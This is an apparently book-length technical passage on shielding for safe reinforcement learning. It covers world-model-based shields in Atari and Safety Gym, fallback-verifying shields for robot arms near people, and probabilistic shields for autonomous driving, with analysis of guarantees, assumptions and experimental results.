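A shield can't tabulate the latent states because there are too many. In DreamerV3, z has 32 variables with 32 possible values each, which gives about 10⁴⁸ combinations before counting h. The shield therefore samples a limited number of imagined runs from the current state.

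### From latent shielding to approximate model-based shielding

*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) introduced this approach as latent shielding. The shield runs the agent's policy forward in the world model, uses a learned classifier to label the imagined states as safe or unsafe, and estimates the probability of a violation in the next 15 steps.

Latent shielding adds noise to the imagined actions, which makes the estimated probability too high and the shield too cautious. According to the slides *Theory and Applications of Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, correcting this takes extra penalties for the agent and a schedule for phasing in the shield, both of which are hard to tune.

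Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, removed the punishments and the schedule. Their shield checks a property called Δ-bounded safety:

P≥1−Δ ( □≤n Ψ )

Ψ is a condition on a single state, such as "no collision, and stopped if the light is red." The box means "always", so the formula requires Ψ to hold now and for the next n steps with probability at least 1 − Δ. The shield checks it before each action:

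1. Encode the current frame into a latent state.
2. Simulate the proposed action in the world model, then let the agent's policy choose the following actions. Repeat this m times.
3. Calculate the share of imagined runs that stay safe.
4. If the share is at least 1 − Δ + ε, carry out the proposed action. Otherwise, use an action from a backup policy.

The margin ε allows for errors in the estimate. The published settings are Δ = 0.1, ε = 0.09 and m = 512, so at least 99% of the runs must be safe. The shield rejects an action if more than five of the 512 runs contain a violation.

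The backup policy also trains in the world model, but it minimises predicted violations and ignores the reward. If a designer already has a safe manoeuvre, such as braking, the shield can use that instead.

The shield calculates the risk of an action by assuming that the agent will then continue with its current policy, whereas the definition for grids assumes the safest policy. Suppose a robot in the upper row of the corridor always moves right. Under the grid definition, the risk of one move is 0.002, but this robot falls into the lava after two slips, and the probability of at least two slips in 15 steps is 45%. The shield would override it immediately. It may therefore block actions that a better policy could follow up safely, especially early in training.

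Sampling takes little computation compared with an exhaustive search. Each decision takes 7,680 imagined steps (512 runs of 15 steps), while a five-step search over the full Atari joystick may have to cover 1.9 million action sequences. Sampling also handles random outcomes, which the emulator search couldn't.

### The cost predictor and the safety critic

During training, the environment labels each state as safe or unsafe. A network called the cost predictor learns to predict a cost of 0 for safe states and 10 for unsafe ones. After training, the shield needs only the frames, although someone still has to define the training labels.

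The cost predictor can spread its uncertainty over neighbouring states. If a crash is equally likely at step 7 or step 8, it can assign a cost of about 5 to each, and the total is still close to 10. A classifier that labels each state separately could miss the crash at both steps.

If the conveyor belt takes more than 15 steps to carry the agent into the acid, a 15-step simulation ends too early to show the danger. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore add a safety critic, a network that estimates the total future cost if the agent continues with its current policy. The shield adds this estimate at the end of each simulated run. Once the critic has learned that the belt leads to acid, a run that ends on the belt receives a high cost even if the simulation stops before the acid.

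Costs lose 0.3% of their weight with each step into the future. The shield counts a run as unsafe if its total discounted cost is at least 10 × 0.997²⁹, or about 9.17, the discounted cost of a violation at step 30. In the Atari experiments, where each action lasts four frames, 30 steps are two seconds of play.

To avoid excessive caution, Goodall and Belardinelli train two critics and use the lower estimate. They also stop counting costs after the first violation, because the costs of two violations far beyond step 30 could otherwise add up to more than 9.17.

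But the critic estimates an average, so it can miss dangers that are likely but uncertain. If an imagined run ends in a state with a 50% chance of an immediate crash, the critic's estimate is about 5, and the run counts as safe. The 30-step limit is also imprecise. A certain violation at step 60 contributes about 8.4, so if the critic overestimates by just 10%, the violation is treated as falling within the limit.

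### How many imagined runs are enough

Each imagined run is either safe or unsafe, so estimating the probability of safety is like estimating the bias of a coin. If the world model were perfect, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality would keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.01, this gives 5.298 / 0.0162, or 328 runs.

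For a learned model, Goodall and Belardinelli reserve half of ε for errors in the model. Halving the permitted sampling error quadruples the number of runs:

m ≥ 2 ln(2/δ) / ε² = 2 × 5.298 / 0.0081 ≈ 1,309

They used 512 runs instead, citing a similar bound that covers only overestimates of safety, which are the dangerous errors.

A calculation supports that choice. If the true probability of a violation is 10% and the model underestimates it by 4.5 percentage points, the most the theorem allows, the model's probability is 5.5%. On average, 512 runs would then contain about 28 violations. The probability of five or fewer, which would let the action through, is less than one in a million. Any serious error is therefore much more likely to come from the world model than from the sampling.

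### How accurate the world model has to be

The bound for a learned model assumes that, in every state, the model's probability for any event at the next step differs from the true one by at most ε/n. For n = 30, this is 0.3 percentage points. A model that assigns zero probability to a crash when the true chance is 0.3% at every step would still meet this condition, although the true probability of a crash over 30 steps is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 8.6%.

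*Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) extends the result to continuous states and actions. The model's error is measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and must be at most ε²/(2n²) in every state, which is 0.0000045 with the same settings. This limits the difference in any probability to 0.15 percentage points. The stricter limit is safer because errors of 0.3 points at each of 30 steps could use up the whole 9-point margin and leave nothing for sampling error.

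For a system with normally distributed noise of a known size, the condition requires the model to predict the average next position to within 0.3% of the noise's standard deviation. If the noise moves a robot by about 1 centimetre, the prediction must be accurate to 0.03 millimetres.

In small discrete systems, counting outcomes can provide the required accuracy. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that it is enough to try each action that the policy uses in a state at least

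|S|² / α² × ln(2|A||S| / δ)

times, where α is the permitted error, |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. On a grid where each move has only four possible results, 4 can replace |S|. With four actions, α = 0.003 and δ = 0.01, this is about 14 million tries of each action in each cell. Tighter formulas would need fewer, but this shows how demanding the condition is even on a grid.

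For images, the proof also assumes that the latent state keeps all the information about the true state that past frames and actions provide. With this assumption, Goodall and Belardinelli show that the error in predicting the next true state is no larger than the error in predicting the next latent state. DreamerV3's training reduces the latent-state error, which lowers this upper bound on the true-state error.

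This is a good reason to use a world model, but it doesn't show that the error is small enough. DreamerV3 also uses free bits, a technique that stops reducing this error once it falls below a set level, so training doesn't aim for the very small values the theorem requires.

| Proved | Assumed |
| --- | --- |
| Enough samples give a good estimate if the world model is accurate | The world model is accurate in every state |
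| A good estimate above 1 − Δ + ε means that the agent's current policy is safe enough for n steps | The cost predictor and critics correctly identify unsafe runs |
| Errors in predicting latent states limit errors in predicting true states | The latent state keeps all the available information |
| No result for the learned backup policy | The backup policy has learned to avoid violations |

The last row matters whenever the shield intervenes, because the shield doesn't check the backup action before using it. The agent always has an action to take, but it may have no safety guarantee in the situations the shield has identified as dangerous.

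### Results on Atari

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on five games, using safety labels from the emulator experiments by Giacobbe and colleagues. Each agent trained for 10 million steps, or 40 million frames, with the usual 25% probability of sticky actions. The table compares DreamerV3 alone, with the shield, and with an adaptive penalty for violations instead of the shield. The violation counts cover all of training.

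| Game | Safety property | No shield | Penalty | Shield |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assault | Avoid enemy hits and overheating | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
| Double Dunk | Stay in bounds and clear the ball before shooting | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | Avoid crashes | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| Kung-Fu Master | Lose no energy or lives | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | Avoid hits, keep enough oxygen and surface only with a diver | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

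The shield reduced violations in every game, by between 21% in Enduro and 97% in Kung-Fu Master. It never lowered the best score by more than a couple of points, and it raised the best score from 14,738 to 44,467 in Assault and from 4,860 to 145,550 in Seaquest. Goodall and Belardinelli suggest that in these games, avoiding violations also helps the agent score.

However, each result comes from a single training run, and the best score is from a single episode, so the size of the improvements is uncertain. In Enduro, two unshielded algorithms without world models, IQN (129,012 violations) and Rainbow (108,000), had fewer violations than the shielded agent. Goodall and Belardinelli couldn't explain this.

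Violation counts over a whole training run can also be far from what the guarantee describes. In Enduro, the shielded agent had about one violation every 76 steps, or 0.4 per 30 steps, while the shield's target was at most a 10% chance of any violation in 30 steps. In Kung-Fu Master, the average was only 0.03 per 30 steps. These comparisons don't test the guarantee directly, because the counts include early training and several violations can occur close together.

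### Results on Safety Gym

Safety Gym is a set of simulated robot tasks for testing safe learning. In the three tasks Goodall and Belardinelli used, a robot must reach as many targets as possible in an episode of typically 1,000 frames while staying out of marked hazard areas. The agent receives colour images of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses two continuous motor commands. PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 use a simple robot, and CarGoal1 uses one with two separately driven wheels. PointGoal2 has a larger arena and more obstacles, including vases that the robot must not hit.

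The shield from the Atari experiments performed erratically in Safety Gym. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the agent and the shield working against each other. If the shortest path to a target crosses a hazard, the agent steers towards the hazard, the backup policy brakes, and the agent steers towards it again because its training takes no account of the shield. This conflict is weaker in many Atari games because violations also reduce the score.

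To fix this, they changed how the agent learns rather than how the shield works. Normally, an action becomes more likely if it leads to a high total reward G. With the simplest change, the agent learns from

G − α · Gᶜ

where Gᶜ is the total future cost of violations and α sets the size of the penalty. The agent can then learn to go around the hazard by itself.

Two further methods keep this penalty and also reduce the reward for dangerous behaviour:

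- **PLPG** compares the chance of staying safe after the chosen action with the average chance under the backup policy. If the action is much more dangerous, the method reduces its reward to nearly zero.
- **COPT** looks for imagined runs that violate the property and reduces the reward from them.

COPT is meant to remove the reward from unsafe runs, but with the published settings, its formula leaves a run with one early violation about half its reward, compared with about 70% for a run with no violations.

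The next table gives averages over five training runs. The results without a shield come from Goodall and Belardinelli's slides. The adaptive penalty is the same type of baseline as in the Atari experiments, and the shielded agent uses the simple fixed penalty.

| Task | Measure | No shield | Adaptive penalty | Shield and fixed penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PointGoal1, 1 million frames | Violations | 66,146 | 24,996 | 9,354 |
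| | Reward | 21.85 | 19.15 | 17.32 |
| PointGoal2, 1.5 million frames | Violations | 292,606 | 52,157 | 29,720 |
| | Reward | 21.25 | 15.78 | 10.64 |
| CarGoal1, 1 million frames | Violations | 87,917 | 28,639 | 11,423 |
| | Reward | 17.42 | 11.23 | 8.87 |

The shielded agents had 43% to 63% fewer violations than agents with the adaptive penalty, and 86% to 90% fewer than agents with neither a shield nor the penalty. Shielding reduced reward more here than on Atari. In PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, the shielded agent earned about half the reward of the unprotected one.

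Part of the improvement may come from the fixed penalty, which Goodall and Belardinelli didn't test without the shield. The adaptive penalty has no shield, but it also tolerates a small amount of cost. The experiments therefore show that the shield and the fixed penalty work in combination, but not how much the shield contributes.

PLPG and COPT made little difference in these shorter runs. Their advantage appeared when training on PointGoal1 continued to 10 million frames and the agent with only the simple penalty became unstable. Its final reward was 16.60, compared with 19.45 for PLPG, 18.66 for COPT and 19.74 for the adaptive penalty. Goodall and Belardinelli say that more work is needed to establish what convergence guarantees, if any, PLPG and COPT have.

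### Learning about danger from violations

The main objection to these shields is that the world model must be accurate near danger, and it learns about danger from violations. If an agent has never overheated the gun in Assault, its cost predictor has no basis for predicting overheating. As with other learned shields, a working shield also limits new data about unsafe states, so the old data may not cover a different route into danger that the policy finds later.

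Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge part of this problem. Every component starts untrained, so there are few guarantees early in training. They suggest starting with existing recordings or expert demonstrations. This could prevent many accidents, but only if the recordings include violations or someone can label dangerous states without entering them.

They also argue that the model may need to be accurate only in the part of the state space that matters for safety. The model would then have much less to learn, since errors in predicting the score or the background would be acceptable. But the safety-relevant part includes the states just before a violation, where data are hardest to collect safely.

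For continuous systems, Goodall and Belardinelli cite results on how much data ensures an accurate model when the system has a known mathematical form, such as linear dynamics with normally distributed noise. These results make the guarantee usable for some robots whose state is measured directly, but they don't cover a neural network that learns its own state from images.

Goodall and Belardinelli's slides propose a world model that also estimates its own uncertainty. The shield could then intervene in unfamiliar situations as well as in those that look dangerous. The current shield can't distinguish a state that the model has learned is safe from one where the model has too little data to predict a violation.

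Uncertainty estimates would also help with errors that the agent and the shield share because they use the same world model. If the encoder misses a small enemy, the policy doesn't avoid it and the imagined runs don't include it. Training can make this worse, because the policy learns whatever earns a high reward in the model, including behaviour that works only because a prediction is wrong. The emulator-based shield avoided this problem because it didn't rely on the agent's view of the game.

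## Verifying a fallback manoeuvre at every step: robot arms and continuous-control benchmarks

If a robot can always stop safely, its shield can check before each action whether a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop, will still work afterwards. If it will, the robot takes the action. Otherwise, the robot starts the fallback that the shield verified one step earlier. The shield computes nothing for states the robot never reaches, so it needs neither a grid nor a table of every dangerous state.

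In the braking car example, the agent makes one decision per second and can change the car's speed by up to 2 m/s each time. The car is driving at 4 m/s, 20 metres from a wall, when the agent proposes accelerating to 6 m/s. The car would travel 5 metres in that second and have 15 metres left. Stopping from 6 m/s takes 9 metres, so the shield permits the action. A second later, the agent proposes accelerating to 8 m/s. That would leave 8 metres, but stopping would take 16, so the shield makes the car brake instead. The car is then driving at 4 m/s with 10 metres left, and the agent can make a new proposal.

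### Why one verified fallback is enough

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) turns this into a general method. The method needs a model of the dynamics, a fallback policy, and a set of states in which the fallback keeps the system safe forever. For the car, these are the states in which it has stopped away from the wall. A state is recoverable if the fallback takes the system from there to one of these permanently safe states within N steps, without passing through an unsafe state.

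A short induction proves that the robot only ever visits recoverable states:

1. The robot starts in a permanently safe state, which is recoverable.
2. Suppose the current state is recoverable. If the shield permits the agent's action, the next state is recoverable, because that is what the shield checked.
3. If the shield rejects the action, the robot takes the next step of the fallback. The rest of the fallback still leads to a permanently safe state, so the next state is recoverable in this case too.

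Recoverable states are safe, so the robot stays safe for as long as it runs. A simulation of only N steps can guarantee this because it must end in a permanently safe state. The Atari search of Giacobbe and colleagues didn't require this, so its guarantee ended at the horizon. The robot also can't reach a stuck state, because it always has the fallback.

For a walking robot, a permanently safe state means standing upright at rest, and stopping a running robot without a fall is a hard control problem. Bastani proposes using reinforcement learning to train a recovery policy that does this. The policy needs no proof of correctness, because the shield simulates it from the state each proposed action would lead to and permits the action only if the simulation succeeds. A bad recovery policy therefore makes the shield more cautious but not unsafe. The learned backup policy in Goodall and Belardinelli's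 world-model shields took over without such a check.

A balanced pole is harder because the slightest disturbance topples it. Bastani adds a simple feedback controller and computes a region around the upright position where this controller provably keeps the pole up. Only this region needs a proof in advance, and the proof requires polynomial dynamics. For other systems, Bastani uses a polynomial approximation, which gives up the formal guarantee.

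### What the method gives up compared with synthesis

The check simulates at most about N steps per decision. On the road with two other cars, where a grid needed 2 × 10¹⁴ cells, the shield simulates at most about 200 steps of braking. Each additional car adds only one more predicted path to compare with these steps.

A fallback shield blocks more actions than it has to. It blocks any action after which one particular manoeuvre would fail, whereas a synthesised shield blocks an action only if no strategy in its model can keep the system safe afterwards. For example, if a car's fallback is to brake in a straight line, the shield blocks any action that leaves too little room to stop before a wall, even if the car could steer around it.

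It also handles fewer kinds of safety property. Shields synthesised from temporal logic can enforce rules about order and timing, such as the three-second rule for the water tank's valve. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues surveyed 47 studies with hard safety guarantees and found that recent work mostly deals with keeping a system stable or reaching a goal without hitting anything. They give waiting at a red light as an example of the more complex rules that real applications need.

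Some tasks have no permanently safe state. In one Safety Gym task, the robot has to press a series of buttons. The correct button becomes forbidden as soon as the robot touches it, so a robot that stops there is breaking a rule. The shield for this task therefore ignores the buttons and only prevents collisions.

### Planning a recovery that also serves the task

Braking is a poor response to an obstacle that the robot could drive around. As in the Safety Gym experiments of Goodall and Belardinelli, the agent and the shield can work against each other, and the agent never experiences driving around the obstacle.

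Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) call the resulting loss "recovery regret" in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. In each state where the shield intervenes, they compare the best achievable return with the return from taking the fallback action and then acting optimally. Recovery regret is the average of this difference, weighted by how often the robot visits those states.

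To reduce it, they replace the fixed fallback with a planner. When the shield rejects an action, the planner searches for a sequence of actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

Here r is the reward at each step, γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, and Q is the agent's estimate of the reward after the plan ends. The planner considers only states from which the original fallback would still work, so the safety proof doesn't change. The robot carries out the first action of the plan, or the original fallback if the planner finds no plan. The agent learns from both the planner's actions and its own, and receives a large penalty for each action the shield rejects.

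Banerjee and colleagues used 13 simulated tasks, eight of them with moving obstacles. In the hardest, the goal lies inside two thick circular walls that rotate, and the robot has to pass through a gap in each. One version of the robot can accelerate in any direction, and its state consists of two coordinates, two velocities and the angle of each wall. The other has two separately driven wheels.

The table shows the average number of interventions per episode and the final return over five training runs. Episodes last at most 500 steps.

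| Task | Robot | Interventions, fixed fallback | Interventions, planned recovery | Return, fixed fallback | Return, planned recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving obstacles | Any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Two wheels | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick rotating walls | Any direction | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls | Two wheels | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

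In the paper's results table, the shield intervened an average of 90.4 times with the fixed fallback and 21.3 times with planning across all eight tasks with moving obstacles, a reduction of 76%. The paper's text gives 124.1 and 24.7 instead. Planning helped least for the two-wheeled robot among moving obstacles, where the shield still intervened about 105 times per episode.

Three unshielded algorithms that discourage violations through penalties or constraints earned negative returns in all eight tasks. Some rarely hit anything, but only because they had learned to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles.

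Banerjee and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited search, recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ, where n is the planning horizon. With their five-step horizon and a typical γ of 0.99, γⁿ is still 0.95, so the theorem explains little of the improvement, and the evidence for short plans comes from the experiments.

Planning a recovery took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which is too slow for most robots. The method also needs an exact, deterministic model of everything that moves, including the walls.

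### A robot arm next to a person

No one can predict exactly what a person will do next, so simulating a single future isn't enough to verify that a manoeuvre is safe. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses reachable sets instead. A person's reachable set contains every point that any part of their body could occupy within a given time.

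The shield relies on the assumptions that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from an industrial safety standard, and that sensors measure every joint position to within a known error. If that error is at most e metres, a wrist must be within e + 2t metres of its measured position after t seconds. The shield encloses each body part in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, that grows with time to cover this distance. It also encloses the movement of each link of the robot arm in capsules, because a program can check very quickly whether two capsules overlap.

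The agent chooses new target angles for the arm's six joints every 200 milliseconds. The shield runs every 4 milliseconds, or 50 times as often:

1. It takes the next 4 milliseconds of the intended trajectory, the path towards the agent's target.
2. It adds a failsafe trajectory, which brakes the arm to a full stop along the same path.
3. It checks whether any capsule of the arm could touch any capsule of the person before the arm has stopped.
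4. If not, the arm carries out the 4 milliseconds of intended movement, and the shield stores the new failsafe trajectory. If contact is possible, the arm follows the failsafe trajectory from the previous check.

The induction works as before, with a stopped arm as the permanently safe state. Because the check runs so often, the agent can begin a movement that might become dangerous later, and the shield interrupts it only if the person comes too close.

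How close the arm can work to a person depends mostly on how fast it can brake. Normal movements are limited to an acceleration of 2 rad/s², which is gentle on the joints, while the failsafe trajectory can use the manufacturer's limit of 10 rad/s². From the top joint speed of 2 rad/s, an emergency stop takes about 0.23 seconds, including the time to build up the braking force. A person can move 45 centimetres in that time. If the arm could brake only at the lower limit, stopping would take more than a second and the person could move over 2 metres, so the arm could rarely move at full speed at a shared workbench.

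The arm is guaranteed to stop completely before any contact. A person may still walk into the stopped arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. This definition follows an industrial standard for robots, and an arm that can't avoid every movement a person makes couldn't meet a stricter one.

### Collisions and success in simulation

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in a simulation with one motion-capture recording of a person walking to a table and using a wrench. They varied the recording's position by up to 20 centimetres in each direction and its start time by up to a second.

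| | Random targets | Person blocks the direct path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous collisions without a shield | About 20% of episodes | Almost every episode at first, about 25% later |
| Dangerous collisions with the shield | None | None |
| Reaching the target without a shield | About 65% of episodes | Did not learn to get past the person |
| Reaching the target with the shield | About 65% of episodes | Learned to move around the person |

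With random targets, the shield did not improve performance, and the unshielded agent learned slightly faster. When the person blocked the direct path, the agent could learn only with the shield. Collisions ended the episode, so the unshielded agent seldom got far enough to find a way around.

With random targets, the shielded agent failed in about 10% of episodes because the recorded person walked into the stopped arm. In another 25%, the agent ran out of time, mostly because the person was in the way. The recorded person couldn't react to the arm, but a real person would probably have walked around it in some of these cases.

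The proof rules out dangerous collisions in a simulation that satisfies its assumptions, so their absence mainly confirms that the program is correct. The simulation doesn't test whether real sensors locate a person within the stated error or whether a startled person stays below 2 m/s. Thumm and Althoff also assume that the arm follows its planned path exactly, although they cite a method that allows for deviations.

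### Replacement, projection and masking

A full stop is only one possible response to an unsafe action. Krasowski and colleagues divide shields into three types:

- **Replacement** substitutes another action, either the fallback or a randomly chosen safe one.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the agent's choice, as the shield of Kim and colleagues does with a robot's velocity.
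- **Masking** lets the agent choose only among safe actions, like the pre-shields on grids.

The car is moving at 6 m/s, 15 metres from the wall. The agent selects an action that would increase its speed by 2 m/s, but the car could not stop in time if it sped up at all.

| Response | Change in speed | Changes permitted one second later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replacement with the fallback | −2 m/s | −2 to about +0.7 m/s |
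| Projection | 0 | Only −2 m/s |
| Masking | Agent chooses between −2 and 0 | Depends on the choice |

Projection changes the agent's action as little as possible, but it leaves the car exactly 9 metres from the wall at a speed from which it needs 9 metres to stop. The car then has to brake as hard as it can.

Krasowski and colleagues observed the same effect when they compared the three types on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms with ten training runs each. All three types prevented every violation. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and intervened least. Projection often put the agent in states with few safe actions left, and small numerical errors sometimes left the program without a solution.

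The result for masking is less informative because, with continuous actions, the version tested can handle only a box of safe actions centred on the middle of the full range. In the car example, the full range runs from −2 to 2 and the safe part from −2 to 0, so the only such box is the single action 0. Masking works much better with a short list of discrete actions, where the shield can check each one.

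This comparison also used a safe set computed in advance, for systems with at most six state variables. Computing all safe actions at each moment takes too long for a robot arm near a person. Krasowski and colleagues regard a fallback as the only feasible replacement in such cases.

A constant penalty for every intervention improved both replacement and projection on the quadrotor, where the average reward exceeded that of the unshielded agents. Penalties worked less well in the button task from Safety Gym, which Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tested in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*. A penalty of 0.01 had no effect on the number of interventions, while a penalty of 0.1 made the agent prioritise avoiding the shield and neglect the task.

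### Fewer emergency stops, and a test on a real arm

Sudden stops strain the joints and can alarm people nearby. The arm's original shield looks only 4 milliseconds ahead before the stop begins, so it often lets the arm start a movement that it has to interrupt a moment later.

Thumm and colleagues therefore add a second check at the start of each action. It predicts the whole action, followed by a stop, and changes the action if the arm's path would cross the person's reachable set. One version, proactive replacement, tries random actions until one passes the check. The other, proactive projection, moves the target to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. If the method finds no safe action, the robot takes a neutral one, such as staying where it is. These methods don't have to be reliable, because the original shield still runs at every step.

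In a simulation, a six-joint arm had to move its hand to a target near a person whose movements were pre-recorded. With the original shield alone, emergency stops occurred in up to 7.5% of the agent's steps early in training and 2.5% after training. Both new methods reduced the 2.5% to about 0.25%, or from ten stops to one in a full episode of 400 steps. Replacement didn't reduce the reward, and projection reduced it slightly. An agent trained instead with a limit on the number of stops never both did the task well and avoided stops.

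Neither method added much computing time per step, except when replacement used up all its attempts without finding a valid action. The ranking was different in Safety Gym, where replacement's random attempts often failed to find a safe action, while projection greatly reduced the number of interventions and reduced reward slightly.

Thumm and colleagues then ran the trained agents on a real Schunk LWA 4P, an arm with six joints. They report that the shielded agent completed the task consistently, and that both new methods let the arm move away from the person more smoothly and with fewer interventions. The runs show that the shield is fast enough for real hardware, but not how safe it is, because they are presented only in a video, without numbers for collisions, interventions or success. They also don't say how the system measured the person's position.

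Tests on robot arms are rare. Only three of the 47 studies in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues involve them, and two of those three include physical experiments.

### Uncertain dynamics and deliberate contact

A fallback that works in simulation may fail if the real system behaves differently. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends Bastani's method to systems with random disturbances. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) also learns the dynamics from data, using a Gaussian process that predicts the next state and the uncertainty of that prediction. The shield then requires the fallback to succeed with high probability rather than with certainty.

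The guarantee limits the total probability of failure over the whole run. If the fallback may fail with probability εₜ at step t, the run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the sum of all the εₜ. A limit of 1% over 1,000 steps allows an average of only 0.001% per step, which requires a very accurate model. Checking at every step also takes up most of the training time.

Grinding, inserting a peg and massaging a person all require contact, so a shield that stops the robot arm before contact would prevent the work. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) explains why shields for these tasks are difficult to build. The dynamics change abruptly when a tool touches a surface, sticks or starts to slide, so a proof for one phase may not hold in the next. Position alone also doesn't determine safety, since a small movement into a stiff surface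 can produce a large force.

Stopping may not be a safe fallback when an arm is pressing on a surface, because an arm that holds its position keeps pressing. The shield would have to limit force (for example, to 5 newtons on a cable) as well as position, and its fallback might have to relax the arm or pull it back. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safety filters handle the transitions between free movement and contact poorly.

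### What the shields knew about the world

In all of these experiments, the shield received the positions of obstacles and people as numbers.

| Experiment | What the agent observed | What the shield used |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotating walls (Banerjee and colleagues) | Robot's position and velocity, angle of each wall | The same state and an exact model of robot and walls |
| Arm and person, 2022 (Thumm and Althoff) | Arm's joints and hand, target, person's wrists and head | Arm's planned path, all human joint positions within a known error, the 2 m/s limit |
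| Arm and person, 2023 (Thumm and colleagues) | Direction and distance to the target, distance to the person's head | Reachable sets of the arm and the person |
| Safety Gym (Thumm and colleagues) | Velocity, acceleration, distances from a laser scanner | Exact position of every obstacle |

In the 2023 arm experiment, the agent received just four numbers, and only one of them, the distance to the person's head, was about the person. It could still train safely because the shield had far more information.

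In Safety Gym, the shield had access to the hazards' locations and prevented every violation in the two tasks where a robot drives to targets among hazards. Goodall and Belardinelli's image-based shield did not have this information, and thousands of violations still occurred during training on tasks of the same type. The difference suggests that the location information helps considerably, although the methods differ in other ways too.

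Krasowski and colleagues state that the proof holds only if the perception system reports the state correctly within its error bounds, so someone has to verify that system as well. If the sensors have a known error of up to 10 centimetres, the shield can account for it by enlarging each capsule by 10 centimetres. But if the sensors miss a person completely, the shield has no capsule to check for that person and permits the arm to move at full speed.

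Obstacles in Safety Gym can also hide one another from the laser scanner. A shield could handle this by assuming that every hidden area might contain an obstacle, but the larger reachable sets would have made the shield more restrictive, so Thumm and colleagues gave it the exact obstacle positions instead.

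## Shields for autonomous driving: traffic models, delay and hidden road users

The robot arm's shield could let a person's capsules grow in every direction because the arm stops from full speed in about a quarter of a second. A car at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds and 12 metres to stop, and in that time a cyclist can cross the car's whole lane. If the shield assumed that every road user could move in any direction, the car would rarely be able to move. A driving shield therefore needs a model of how other road users behave. It also has to allow for the delay between sensing and acting, and for people and cars it can't see.

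### Model-checking an intersection

In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) computed a shield for a left turn at an intersection without traffic lights. The scene contains at most one other car and one pedestrian. The state gives each road user's lane, position along that lane, speed and route. The shielded car follows a fixed path and chooses among four accelerations, from −4 to 2 m/s². The other car obeys simple rules, such as yielding to a crossing pedestrian, with some random acceleration added. The pedestrian walks at 1 m/s, give or take a random 1 m/s.

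The model divides positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 m/s, which gives the shielded car 204 possible states, the other car 793 and the pedestrian 145. A model checker is a program that calculates how likely a model is to satisfy a property. For each action the car could take, it calculates the highest probability of then completing the turn without a collision. The shield permits actions for which this probability exceeds 0.9999. If there are none, the car takes the safest action.

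Real positions fall between the grid points, so the shield takes a weighted average of the probabilities at the surrounding points. Brorholt and colleagues assumed the worst point in each cell of their grid shields, but an average can make a dangerous position look safer than it is. Bouton and colleagues suggest a stricter threshold to absorb this error but don't calculate how strict it must be.

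The table shows collision rates and average run lengths over 10,000 simulations per entry.

| Driver | Pedestrian only | Car only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten rules | 0.05%, 42 steps | 2.18%, 27 steps | 3.62%, 42 steps |
| Learned, no shield | 0.63%, 23 steps | 0.20%, 15 steps | 0.96%, 22 steps |
| Random permitted actions | 0%, 77 steps | 0%, 76 steps | 0%, 87 steps |
| Learned, with shield | 0%, 17 steps | 0%, 22 steps | 0%, 28 steps |

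Even a driver that chose at random among the actions the shield permitted never crashed, so the safety comes from the shield, and learning only makes the car faster. Penalties couldn't replace the shield. When Bouton and colleagues raised the unshielded agent's collision penalty to 5, against a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, the car stayed where it was.

The guarantee is weaker than the 0.9999 that Bouton and colleagues quote, because the threshold applies to each action. By the bound for per-step thresholds, the collision probability over the 28 actions of an average run could reach 0.28%. The simulations had no collisions in 10,000 runs, so the real probability is lower, but this result only puts it below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence.

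The simulated traffic also followed the same rules as the shield's model, and the shield read exact positions, speeds and routes from the simulator, including whether the other car would turn. On a real road it would have to infer the route from indicators and lane position. If a driver signals a turn and then goes straight on, the shield will have calculated its probabilities for the wrong route.

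*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) argues that idealised models don't cope well with the randomness and complexity of real traffic. It uses predictions of other road users' behaviour to restrict exploration at intersections, and trains the car to cross while making others brake as little as possible. This avoids specifying a full model, but the restriction is only as reliable as the predictions.

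### A separate small model for each encounter

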